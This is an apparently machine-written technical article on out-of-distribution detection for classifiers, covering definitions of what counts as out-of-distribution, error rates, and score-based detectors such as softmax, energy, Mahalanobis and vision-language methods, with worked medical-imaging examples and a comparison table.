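# Out-of-distribution detection in open-world machine learning, and its calibration with human labels

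## What counts as an out-of-distribution input

A machine-learning classifier learns from examples of a fixed set of classes, then assigns every input to one of those classes. Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs unlike the training data so that they can be handled, usually by a person, before the classifier's output causes harm. Inputs like the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and the rest are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

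*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) illustrates the task with a classifier trained to separate brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. If it receives a scan from a patient with some other disease, both of its possible outputs are wrong, so a detector should flag the scan as out-of-distribution (OOD) and send it to a specialist. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses a similar example, but its training data contain scans of healthy brains and brains with tumours, and the Alzheimer's scan is OOD. Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on both the input and the model's training data.

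The classifier often fails to report low confidence on such a scan. Most classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into class probabilities summing to one. It uses exponentials, so small differences in the raw outputs become large differences in probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. The paper also found that these probabilities still tend to be lower for OOD inputs than for ID ones, and detection relies on that difference.

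### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a score g(x) for each input x, a single number that is higher when the input looks more in-distribution, and compares it with a threshold λ. If g(x) > λ the detector accepts the input as ID; otherwise it flags the input as OOD. In the set-up of Vishwakarma and colleagues, inputs arrive one at a time from a mixture. A fraction γ of them come from an OOD distribution D_ood and the remaining 1 − γ from the ID distribution D_id, and nobody knows γ or either distribution in advance. Two rates describe how the detector does:

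- True positive rate: TPR(λ) = P(g(x) > λ) for x drawn from D_id, the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts.
- False positive rate: FPR(λ) = P(g(x) > λ) for x drawn from D_ood, the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts.

If in-distribution inputs are the positives, raising the threshold λ lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The system then accepts fewer out-of-distribution inputs but rejects more in-distribution ones. In medical imaging, a false positive occurs when the system classifies a patient as healthy because their disease is not among its known classes. A false negative occurs when an ordinary scan is unnecessarily sent to a specialist.

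Papers mostly report two summaries of this trade-off. FPR@95 is the FPR at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, and lower is better. AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR as the threshold varies, which equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. A detector can have a high AUROC and still accept many OOD inputs at the FPR@95 threshold. Suppose ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with means 2 and 0, and both have standard deviation 1. The AUROC is then 92%, but the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about 0.36, and 36% of OOD scores lie above it. With the means four apart instead of two, as in an illustration by Vishwakarma and colleagues, the FPR@95 drops below 1%.

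Neither summary depends on γ, but the proportion of accepted inputs that are OOD does. In the harder example, if 30% of incoming inputs are OOD, about 14% of accepted inputs will be OOD; if 1% are, the proportion falls to 0.4%.

Here, ID is the positive class, and a high score means ID. Many papers reverse this, so the sign is worth checking in each one. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, gives OOD inputs the label 1 and flags any input that scores above the threshold. Papers on anomaly detection and on conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn scores into statistical guarantees, also often use scores that increase with strangeness. Swapping the classes and negating the score leaves AUROC unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, but it changes FPR@95 and the area under the precision-recall curve, another common summary.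 With OOD as the positive class, FPR@95 is the share of ordinary scans flagged when the detector catches 95% of the strange ones. Flagging an ordinary scan has different consequences from missing a strange one.

### Neighbouring problems

Several older fields also look for unfamiliar inputs, and their overlapping terms are easy to confuse. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to distinguish them in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as a single class. A system that inspects parts for scratches doesn't need to tell the good parts apart, whereas an OOD detector works alongside a classifier and must preserve its accuracy on the in-distribution classes. Outlier detection has no training phase and instead receives a whole dataset at once and picks out the points that differ from the majority.

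Open-set recognition is harder to distinguish from OOD detection, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the two address the same problem in classification. The fields differ mostly in convention. Open-set researchers split one dataset, for example by training on the digits 0 to 5 and treating 6 to 9 as unknown, while OOD researchers treat one dataset as ID and others as OOD. Open-set work also discourages the use of extra training data. These conventions were merging by mid-2024. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, searched the leading conferences and journals for open-set papers built on models that combine images and text. They found none and concluded that open-set recognition had become the hard form of OOD detection.

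Inputs that closely resemble the training classes are called near-OOD and are hard to detect. Examples are a 7 shown to a classifier of the digits 0 to 5, or a scan of a different dementia shown to the Alzheimer's classifier. A chest X-ray shown to the Alzheimer's classifier would be far-OOD. A detector can do very well on far-OOD inputs and still be of little use in the clinic, where a disease missing from the training classes is likely to be near-OOD.

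Misclassification detection means identifying when the classifier's answer is wrong. An Alzheimer's scan that the classifier calls healthy is misclassified but still ID, because Alzheimer's is one of the classifier's classes. The scan of the patient with another disease is OOD because none of the classes is correct for it. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting misclassified inputs and detecting OOD inputs as separate problems, but used the highest softmax probability for both, and it worked fairly well. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%, and it separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%.

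That convenience makes it easy to confuse the two problems, as some clinical papers do. *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset* sets aside images in the tail of the model's confidence distribution and labels them out-of-distribution. *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* applies an uncertainty threshold to 18,914 hospital scans. Its model classified the 5,564 scans that passed with 90.2% accuracy, and the paper counted the other 70% as out-of-distribution. Some of those were old scans of poor quality, so they may really differ from the training data. But the threshold separates scans by the model's uncertainty, not by their source or the disease they show. Much of this is better called selective classification, which means making a prediction only when the model is confident. The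 survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) places selective classification within the training distribution.

Confidence calibration means matching a model's stated probabilities to how often it is correct, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. It concerns only ID data. Yang and colleagues use an early detection method, ODIN, to show how much the aims of confidence calibration and OOD detection can differ. ODIN divides the model's raw outputs by a large constant before the softmax. This widens the gap between ID and OOD scores, but the resulting score may no longer be meaningful as a probability of being correct. Calibrating a detector, by contrast, means setting its threshold or reshaping its score using evidence about which inputs it accepts.

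### Two definitions that conflict

All of the above leaned on a loose notion of "unlike the training data", and the literature has two ways of tightening it.

Under the distribution definition, an input is OOD if it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel frame the problem this way, as does *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Under the class definition, an input is OOD if it belongs to none of the known classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) adapts this definition to photographs, counting an image as OOD if it contains no object from any ID class. Yang and colleagues start with the distribution definition but argue that for most tasks "distribution" should refer to the distribution of labels, which leads them to the class definition.

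The distribution definition covers both covariate shift and semantic shift, while the class definition covers only semantic shift. Covariate shift changes how known classes look but not their labels, so the input distribution P(X) changes while the set of classes stays the same. Semantic shift introduces new classes, which changes the label distribution P(Y) and, as a result, P(X).

A second difference gets less attention but matters a good deal when people label inputs. A specialist can in principle tell whether a scan shows a known disease by looking at it, although specialists sometimes disagree. They can't see where the scan came from. If two identical images came from different places, one from the training hospital and one from elsewhere, they could have different status under the distribution definition, and no labeller could tell which was which.

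A car in fog is a textbook case where the two definitions conflict. It is ID by class because it is still a car, but OOD by distribution if all the training photographs were taken on clear days. The same conflict occurs in medicine. *ConvNeXt–KAN* describes a classifier that grades Alzheimer's disease into four stages from MRI scans, with 94.5% accuracy on held-out scans from its own dataset. Accuracy fell to about 62% on an outside collection of 292 images with the same four labels but different patients and imaging conditions. A perfect detector under the class definition would accept all 292 images, including the more than a third that the classifier gets wrong, while a perfect detector under the distribution definition would reject them all, including those it grades correctly.

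Li and colleagues lean towards making models cope with such shifts and regret that detecting them has become the popular alternative. Yang and colleagues take a similar line for ordinary image classification but make an exception for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps answer only on data exactly like its training data. They describe OOD inputs in general as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". This is sensible advice for a designer, but it doesn't settle which inputs are OOD, since "cannot" becomes clear only after testing and "does not want to" is a policy. Early work was also inconsistent with the class definition. Hendrycks and Gimpel counted product reviews as OOD for a classifier trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative, although both labels also fit product reviews.

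Photographs usually contain more than one object, which also makes it difficult to decide what counts as OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked images one by one to build a test set free of all 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They excluded any image that contained a known object, even in the background, which left 5,879 images. One of their examples shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges, which are, behind it. A strong network recognises the oranges with enough confidence to pass the threshold, and it would be unreasonable to count that as an error. Their rule makes sense for scoring detectors but is less suitable in the clinic. A scan that shows both Alzheimer's and a second disease that is not a training class is ID under the same rule, so a perfect detector lets it through, the classifier reports Alzheimer's, and nothing prompts anyone to look for the second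 disease. Under the distribution definition, the scan would be OOD if the training data contained no such combinations, which seems closer to what a doctor would want here.

Even when an image shows a single object, it can be unclear whether that object belongs to a class. ImageNet's orangutan class lists the general word "orangutan" alongside the Latin name of only the Bornean species, so Bitterwolf and colleagues do not count the Sumatran species as OOD.

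A scan from a patient who develops Alzheimer's at forty is rare but still ID under both definitions, because the disease is a known class and the distribution of Alzheimer's patients includes a few people that young. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) reserves "outlier" for such low-probability samples from the normal distribution and "anomaly" for samples from another distribution, such as a zebra among horses. Li and colleagues likewise note that an input from a sparse region of the training distribution does not necessarily indicate a shift.

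The definitions agree, but nobody can apply the distribution definition from the data alone, because a training set is a finite sample. If it contains no patient under sixty, we can't tell from the training scans whether the forty-year-old belongs to the thin tail of the distribution or to a different population. Valdenegro-Toro counts such inputs as OOD, including dogs of breeds missing from the training set, even though the label "dog" fits them. That amounts to replacing the training distribution with the training set, so an input's status depends on which examples somebody managed to collect.

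The distribution definition is hardest to apply to models pretrained on web-scale data. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can classify photographs into any set of classes a user types in, with no further training. Miyai and colleagues argue that an input to such a model is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named, regardless of the pretraining data, which cover a vast range of things. This is the class definition with "named" in place of "known", so a photograph of a zebra can change from OOD to ID when the user adds "zebra" to the list, even though the model is the same.

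OOD is harder to define for language models, since many of them also lack a list of classes. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between ID and OOD as having become blurry for models trained on such broad text. Its detector is a small auxiliary model that reads how a language model's internal activations change from layer to layer, and it uses neither class labels nor OOD samples. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) makes the distribution definition usable by working with a narrow training set. The experiment trains a character-level language model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories that should contain essentially no typing errors. It then inserts one error into each of a chosen percentage of the words, so the errors can be called OOD with some confidence, and the degree of shift is known. The same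 paper also treats jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to break its safety rules, as OOD, but that is much harder to verify for a model trained on the web.

*OODBench* (2026) still uses the distribution definition for large vision-language models. GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, answered 65.13% of the questions correctly on one of its OOD sets, and the paper takes this as evidence that OOD inputs and hallucinations are different. That conclusion is sound but limited. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, so the model may have coped with unfamiliar images or may have seen many like them.

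### What an open world adds

The problem predates the term "OOD detection", which Yang and colleagues date to 2017. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop identified novel inputs as an important source of error in neural networks in routine use, and proposed a measure of novelty to indicate when a network's outputs were reliable. His example was a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the modern field's baseline score and its first standard tasks.

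In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2014) objected that open-set recognition treated the unknown as fixed, although a deployed system keeps encountering new classes. They defined open-world recognition as a loop in which the system assigns each input to a known class or labels it unknown, people label the unknowns, and the system adds the new classes to the known ones and learns them without retraining from scratch. They also required every class recogniser to limit its "open space risk", which is roughly what fraction of the region it assigns to a class lies far from any training example. They showed that thresholding a score can limit this risk if the score decays with distance from known examples, but that thresholding an arbitrary classifier's output is not enough.

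In that loop, an input's OOD status can change over time, because labelling can turn an unknown disease into a known class. The newer systems of Vishwakarma and colleagues and of Yamada and colleagues keep the classes fixed and use human labels only to adjust the detector. Their mathematics is written in terms of two distributions, but the person in the loop judges one input at a time, so in practice D_ood is the distribution of whatever people call OOD.

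D_ood can change even when the classes and D_id stay the same. In the earlier example, ID scores were centred on 2, OOD scores were centred on 0, and the FPR@95 was 36%. If a different disease that looks more like Alzheimer's becomes common and its scans score around 1, the detector will still accept 95% of ID scans at the same threshold, but it will accept 74% of the OOD ones. Testing on ID data would not reveal this change. A batch of OOD scans collected before deployment would not have revealed it either, which is why Vishwakarma and colleagues argue that such a batch cannot guarantee any particular FPR.

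## Scores computed from a classifier trained on known classes

How much the FPR rises when the unknown diseases change depends on the score g(x). Most detectors are post-hoc, meaning they compute this score from an already trained classifier without changing the classifier. Post-hoc detectors are especially suited to large models, because few users could afford to retrain one and some of the training data are private.

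The two main sources for a score are a trained classifier's logits and its features. The logits are the outputs of the last layer, one per known class, and they go into the softmax. The features are the outputs of the layer before that, usually several hundred to a few thousand numbers describing the input. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. In the formulas below, z₁ to z_K are the logits for the K known classes and φ(x) is the feature vector. Some formulas have the opposite sign from the original papers, so that a high g(x) always means ID.

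### Scores from the logits

The oldest of these scores is the maximum softmax probability:

g(x) = max_k exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Using the maximum softmax probability as a score relies on that probability being low when an input belongs to none of the classifier's classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that this often holds, but less so when the unknown inputs are closer to the training data. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the score separated newspaper text from tweets with an AUROC of 80%. For blog posts, whose style is closer to a newspaper's, the AUROC was only 61%, and the tagger's average confidence on them was 93%.

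Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the score depends only on the differences between logits. For example, a three-class classifier might produce logits (10, 9, 1) for one input and (3, 0, 0) for another. The first input matches two classes strongly, as a photograph of a husky might if the classes include both huskies and malamutes. The second matches one class weakly and the others not at all. Their maximum softmax probabilities are 0.73 and 0.91, so a detector using this score would flag the first input as out-of-distribution before the second.

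The maximum logit, g(x) = max_k z_k, reverses the order, giving scores of 10 and 3. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it for this situation in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. ImageNet has many near-duplicate classes, and a classifier may split its probability between them because the exact breed is hard to determine, even though the animal is familiar. With a network trained on ImageNet, the maximum logit lowered the average FPR@95 from 41.3% to 35.8%. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes hardly overlap, the average AUROC rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%, which fits this explanation.

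Detection by maximum logit works only if known objects match some class more strongly than unknown objects do. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) interprets the maximum logit as a measure of how many attributes of the known classes an input contains, and supports this with a proposition in which every OOD input scores below every ID input. This is an idealisation, since it would make detection perfect. If huskies are a known class and wolves are not, a wolf may score higher than a husky half hidden behind a car, because more husky attributes are visible in the wolf.

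Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used all the logits instead of the largest one:

g(x) = T · log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

T is a constant called the temperature, usually 1 here. The formula is called the energy score because it is the negative of free energy in physics. The energy score is 10.3 for the husky and 3.1 for the other input. At T = 1, it always lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus log K, so the energy score and the maximum logit usually agree unless many classes have similar logits.

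The energy score also helps explain the weakness of softmax. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both tend to be larger for ID inputs, so the subtraction cancels part of the signal. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Over six OOD datasets, using the energy score instead of the maximum softmax probability cut the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%, but raised the average AUROC by only one point. For images of textures, AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

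Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, because training lowers the energy of ID examples. The usual training loss doesn't guarantee this, because it depends on the logits only through the softmax. For example, the logits (3, 0, 0) and (10, 7, 7) have the same loss, but their energy scores are 3.1 and 10.1. The energy score works when networks learn to give familiar inputs large logits, which they often do.

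The large constant in ODIN is also a temperature T, and Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, who introduced the method, set it as high as 1,000. They also shifted every pixel by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raised the top probability:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

ODIN's score is S(x̃; T), the maximum softmax probability at temperature T, where x̃ is the image x with each pixel shifted by ε in the direction that increases S. To a first approximation, the shift raises log S by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient with respect to the pixels. The shift therefore helps separate ID from OOD images if the top probability is more sensitive to the pixels in ID images, and Liang and colleagues observed that it generally was. With one CIFAR-10 network and OOD images cropped from Tiny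 ImageNet, ODIN lowered the FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

*ODIN* chose the temperature T and perturbation size ε separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images from it, and tested on the rest. It reports that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little, but a newly deployed detector has no such images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) searches for ε without using OOD data.

The temperature does more than soften the probabilities. At T = 1000, the two example inputs have top probabilities of 0.33444 and 0.33400, both barely above a third, but the husky now has the higher score. For large T, the top probability is approximately

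1/K + (z_max − z_mean) / (K·T)

so it ranks inputs by how far the top logit stands above the average one. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute nearly this quantity directly. Their score, LogitGap, is the top logit minus the mean of the others, which is 5 for the husky and 3 for the other input. A refined version uses only the N largest logits, because the logits of irrelevant classes mostly add noise. To choose N, it needs at most 100 ID examples and some artificial outliers made by mixing ID features and adding noise.

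The LogitGap paper proves that its score has an FPR no higher than that of softmax at temperatures above 2(K − 1). But the approximation above shows that the two scores rank inputs almost identically at high temperatures, so the theorem is a weak reason to prefer LogitGap. A better reason is that LogitGap needs no temperature and keeps the size of the differences between logits. It also gives (3, 0, 0) and (10, 7, 7) the same score, whereas the energy score changes when a constant is added to every logit, and training does not determine that constant.

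### Scores from the features

Logits keep only the information that helps to tell the known classes apart. If a classifier is trained to distinguish healthy brains from brains with Alzheimer's, its two logits don't need to represent a tumour, but its features may still contain some information about it.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) models the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. From the training data it computes a mean vector μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how widely features spread around their class means in each direction. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

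g(x) = − min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

This distance measures each direction relative to its usual spread. A deviation of 2 counts for much more in a direction where the training features vary by 0.1 than in one where they vary by 5. The original version also combined several network layers and, like ODIN, added a small perturbation to the input. Later work mostly uses only the last feature layer.

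The method assumes that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that both assumptions fail for many modern networks. To see why the second assumption matters, suppose that, in some direction, one class has a variance of 1 and another, equally common, has a variance of 9. The shared variance is then 5. If an input is 4 units from the first class's mean in that direction, its squared distance is 16 using that class's own variance but only 3.2 using the shared variance, so the detector may accept it.

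The main problem in practice was the length of the feature vectors. Nearly all vectors drawn from a thousand-dimensional Gaussian have about the same length, but in SwinV2-B, a strong ImageNet classifier, the lengths varied widely within and between classes. Inputs with short vectors looked in-distribution even when they were not. Images of a single colour tend to produce short vectors because they contain little for the network to respond to. The Mahalanobis detector accepted more than 10% of the images in 10 of 17 sets of such artificial images, none of which a person would mistake for an ImageNet class.

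Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. With SwinV2-B, this reduced the number of artificial image sets on which detection failed from 10 to zero. On NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues had cleaned of known objects, the FPR@95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, the average FPR@95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three models did not improve. Two of them already had feature vectors with well-behaved lengths, so normalising probably discarded information without correcting anything.

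A different correction, relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training features together and subtracts the input's distance to that Gaussian from its class distance. This is meant to cancel whatever makes an input unusual for reasons unrelated to the classes. Normalising the features improved this version too, in 39 of the 44 models.

The k-nearest-neighbours score, introduced for deep networks in 2022, drops the Gaussian assumption. It normalises the features and uses the distance to the k-th closest training example:

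g(x) = − ‖φ̂(x) − φ̂₍ₖ₎‖

The hats mark vectors of length one, so ranking them by distance gives the same order as ranking them by angle. If a class forms a ring in feature space, its mean lies in the empty middle. An unknown input at that mean has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, but the nearest-neighbours score can flag it because it has no close neighbours.

Nearest-neighbour detection has to search the stored training features for every new input. It can also wrongly flag rare but known inputs. If the training set contains five scans of people who developed Alzheimer's around forty and k is 50, most of the neighbours of the next such scan will come from quite different patients, and the detector may flag it. The method's extra flexibility has not helped much at ImageNet scale. Müller and Hein measured an average FPR@95 of 48.9% for nearest neighbours over the same 44 models, 14 points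 worse than Mahalanobis++.

### Hybrids and reshaped activations

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the two sources. It first finds the directions in which the training features vary most, which together form the principal subspace. The part of a new feature vector that lies outside this subspace is its residual, r(x). ViM treats the length of the residual as evidence for an invented extra class, and ranking inputs by the probability of that class is equivalent to using the score

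g(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − w·‖r(x)‖

The constant w, computed from training data, puts the residuals on the same scale as the logits. The formula is the energy score minus a penalty for features that the training data rarely produced. If the husky-like input with logits (10, 9, 1) had a penalty of 8, its score would drop from 10.3 to 2.3. ViM can therefore detect an unknown input that produces a high logit for a known class, provided that the input's features also lie outside the subspace. The features of a near-OOD input built from familiar parts may lie inside it. In the comparison by Müller and Hein, ViM was the best method not based on Mahalanobis distance, though its average FPR@95 ranged from 18% with one model to 72% with another.

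ReAct and ASH keep the energy score but alter the features before they reach the last layer. ReAct caps each feature at a value c, replacing φ_i with min(φ_i, c). Its premise is that OOD inputs often make a few features abnormally large, which inflates the logits. ASH sets features below a chosen percentile to zero. One version, ASH-S, then multiplies the remaining features by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the sums of the features before and after pruning.

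Suppose an ID input has features (5, 3, 1, 1) and an OOD input has (8, 1, 0.5, 0.5). Both sum to 10. With a cap of 4, ReAct reduces the sums to 9 and 6. ASH-S removes the lower half of the features and multiplies the rest by 3.5 for the ID input and by 3.0 for the OOD input. This helps only if ID inputs tend to get the larger factor, which happens when small features make up more of their total than they do for OOD inputs.

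ReAct and ASH can both work very well on ResNet-50, an older image network. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports average FPR@95 values for ImageNet of 57.5% with plain energy, 30.8% with ReAct and 22.8% with ASH. *DAVIS* (2026), by the same team, reports that on Swin-B, a newer network, ASH-S accepted 99.5% of OOD inputs and had an AUROC of 16.5%, far worse than guessing. Reversing the score would have given 83.5%, but nobody could know to reverse it without OOD data. A likely cause is that ResNet-50's features are never negative, whereas Swin-B's take both signs, so summing Swin-B's features no longer measures how strongly the network responds.

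The type of network doesn't fully explain these differences. Müller and Hein also measured an FPR@95 of 99.4% for ReAct on a ResNet-50. They used a somewhat different set of OOD images, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap, and how the network was trained probably matters more. Anyone choosing a reshaping method needs results for the exact trained model they intend to deploy.

### Newer scores from 2026

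Catalyst itself uses information that most image classifiers discard. Before the final features, a typical network holds a small grid of activations for each feature and averages over the grid. The grids (8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both average 2, although the first contains a strong local response and the second a weak one everywhere. Catalyst takes the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each grid, caps it as ReAct does, and adds up the results. It then multiplies an existing score by this sum:

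g(x) = (Σ_i min(s_i(x), c)) · g₀(x)

Here s_i is the chosen statistic for grid i and g₀ is the original score. Hassan and colleagues call this elastic scaling. Combined with ReAct on ResNet-50, it lowered the average FPR@95 from 30.8% to as little as 17.0%. The method assumes that known objects produce stronger responses than unknown ones. This is plausible for far-OOD images such as textures, but a sharp photograph of an unknown animal also produces strong responses. The gains were marginal for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from the similar CIFAR-100. DAVIS puts the same discarded statistics into the features themselves, so distance scores can use them too.

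In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) measure how much an input would increase the diversity of the training data. For each class, they average the matrices φ̂φ̂ᵀ over its training examples to get a matrix ρ, where φ̂ is an example's feature vector scaled to unit length. The Vendi score, 1/Tr(ρ²) in the version used here, is an effective number of distinct examples. Two identical feature vectors have a Vendi score of 1. Adding a third copy leaves the score at 1, but adding a vector at right angles raises it to 1.8. An input's novelty with respect to a class is how much adding it increases the logarithm of that class's Vendi score. The detector sums these increases over the most probable classes, giving more weight to those with higher softmax probabilities. It can also subtract the input's novelty relative to the whole dataset.

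To save time, Pasarkar and Dieng keep only the main direction u_c of each class. The class novelty then depends on the input only through (u_cᵀφ̂(x))², the squared cosine of its angle to that direction. In practice, this makes the method more like older scores that compare an input with one typical direction per class than its description in terms of diversity suggests. The method performed about as well when computed from 1% of the training set, and it avoids inverting a covariance matrix. It is weaker for classes that one direction describes badly, such as those made up of several distinct types.

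TV-OOD, from Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation Estimation*, adds a small trained layer to an existing classifier. The layer outputs a number T(x, y) between −½ and ½ for each input x and label y, where y can be any of the K known classes or an extra label, K + 1, for OOD inputs. Training raises T for correct pairs of input and label and lowers it for pairs matched at random. The average difference between the two estimates their total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If y is the classifier's predicted class, the score is

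g(x) = T(x, y) − m Σ_j m_j T(x, j) − (1 − m) T(x, K+1)

where m is the assumed share of ID inputs, set to 0.5, and m_j is the share of class j among them. The score is high when the predicted class fits the input much better than a random label would. It is low when the OOD label fits well.

For comparison, Ma and colleagues trained a plain ID-versus-OOD classifier on the same outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, its FPR@95 was 57.6%, against 41.6% for TV-OOD, so the change of objective helps. The choice of outliers matters at least as much. When the only outliers were training images cut into blocks and shuffled, a DenseNet with TV-OOD had an FPR@95 of 46.0%, much worse than ViM's 28.7%. Adding a large collection of real outlier images reduced TV-OOD's rate to 24.9%.

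### Scores for models that match images with text

With a vision-language model such as CLIP, a list of words can stand in for outlier images. The model turns an image into a vector h(x) and a class name into a vector t_c, both of length one, and their dot product measures how well the two match. Maximum Concept Matching (MCM) applies the softmax to these similarities:

g(x) = max_c exp(h(x)·t_c / τ) / Σ_j exp(h(x)·t_j / τ)

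The temperature τ controls how sensitive the score is to differences between the logits. Apart from where the logits come from, this score is the same as the maximum softmax probability. It has the same weakness, since it measures only whether one class name fits the image better than the others on the list. If the user names a single class, the score is 1 for every image.

NegLabel, from 2024, adds a second list of names for things that the user does not want to recognise. With n_m for the vectors of these negative labels, the score is the share of the total similarity that falls on the known classes:

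g(x) = Σ_c exp(h(x)·t_c / τ) / [Σ_c exp(h(x)·t_c / τ) + Σ_m exp(h(x)·n_m / τ)]

Suppose the known classes are "cat" and "dog", τ is 0.01, and a photograph of a fox has similarities of 0.25 to "cat" and 0.22 to "dog". Its MCM score is 0.95. If "fox" is on the negative list with a similarity of 0.27, the NegLabel score is 0.12 and the detector flags the image. If the only negative label is "teapot", with a similarity of 0.15, the NegLabel score is almost exactly 1.

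The main design choice is therefore which negative labels to use. NegLabel takes them from WordNet, a large database of English words, and keeps the ones least similar to the known class names. This lowers the chance that a negative label is a synonym for a known class, which would cause the detector to reject ID images. It also tends to remove the near-OOD words, like "fox", that matter most. EOE, also from 2024, instead uses a language model to suggest plausible unknown classes, and adds a penalty term to the ratio.

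*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared several lists of candidate names for unknown objects, using eight vision-language models and a test set of hard near-OOD photographs. The average FPR@95 was 74.6% with WordNet labels and 70.2% with EOE. It fell to 58.6% when a language model supplied twenty close relatives of each known class, and to 13.8% when the list included the unknown objects' true names. The models could mostly recognise these objects once given their names, so the main difficulty was thinking of the right names beforehand. In the clinic, that would mean listing every disease that might turn up, which is hardest for rare diseases.

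### Why no score is best everywhere

Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that no deterministic change to a score can improve AUROC in some cases without risking a loss in others. Suppose the old score ranks input A above input B and the new one does not. If every ID input is A and every OOD input is B, AUROC is lower under the new score. A change that preserves every ranking avoids this risk but cannot improve AUROC. The example in the proof is artificial, but they also found a realistic one, in which a rule that moved features towards the known classes improved AUROC on held-out validation data but lowered it on the target benchmarks.

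Choosing a score therefore requires an assumption about how unknown inputs will differ from known ones. The table lists the assumption behind each method.

| Method | Signal used | Assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Differences between logits | Unknown inputs leave the classifier undecided | Flags known inputs that fit two similar classes; accepts confident errors |
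| Maximum logit | Largest logit | Known objects match some class more strongly | Accepts unknown objects that share many features with a known class |
| Energy | All logits, including their overall size | Networks give familiar inputs large logits | Depends on a constant that the training loss leaves free |
| ODIN | Softmax at high temperature, after shifting the pixels | The shift raises ID scores more | Settings tuned on one kind of OOD input may not suit another |
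| LogitGap | Top logit minus the mean of the others | ID inputs have one dominant logit | Known inputs with several high logits |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance to the nearest class mean | Gaussian classes with equal covariance | Accepts inputs with short feature vectors, such as plain colours |
| Mahalanobis++ | The same, on features of length one | Direction carries the useful information | Little or no gain where lengths were already regular |
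| k-nearest neighbours | Distance to stored training examples | Known inputs have close neighbours | Flags rare known cases; slow search |
| ViM | Energy and the residual outside the main subspace | Unknown inputs leave the subspace | Near-OOD inputs made of familiar parts |
| ReAct | Energy after capping large features | OOD inputs cause a few extreme features | Can fail completely on some trained networks |
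| ASH | Energy after pruning and rescaling features | ID inputs get the larger scaling factor | Reversed rankings on some newer networks |
| Catalyst | An existing score times activation statistics | Known objects cause stronger responses | Small gains on near-OOD inputs |
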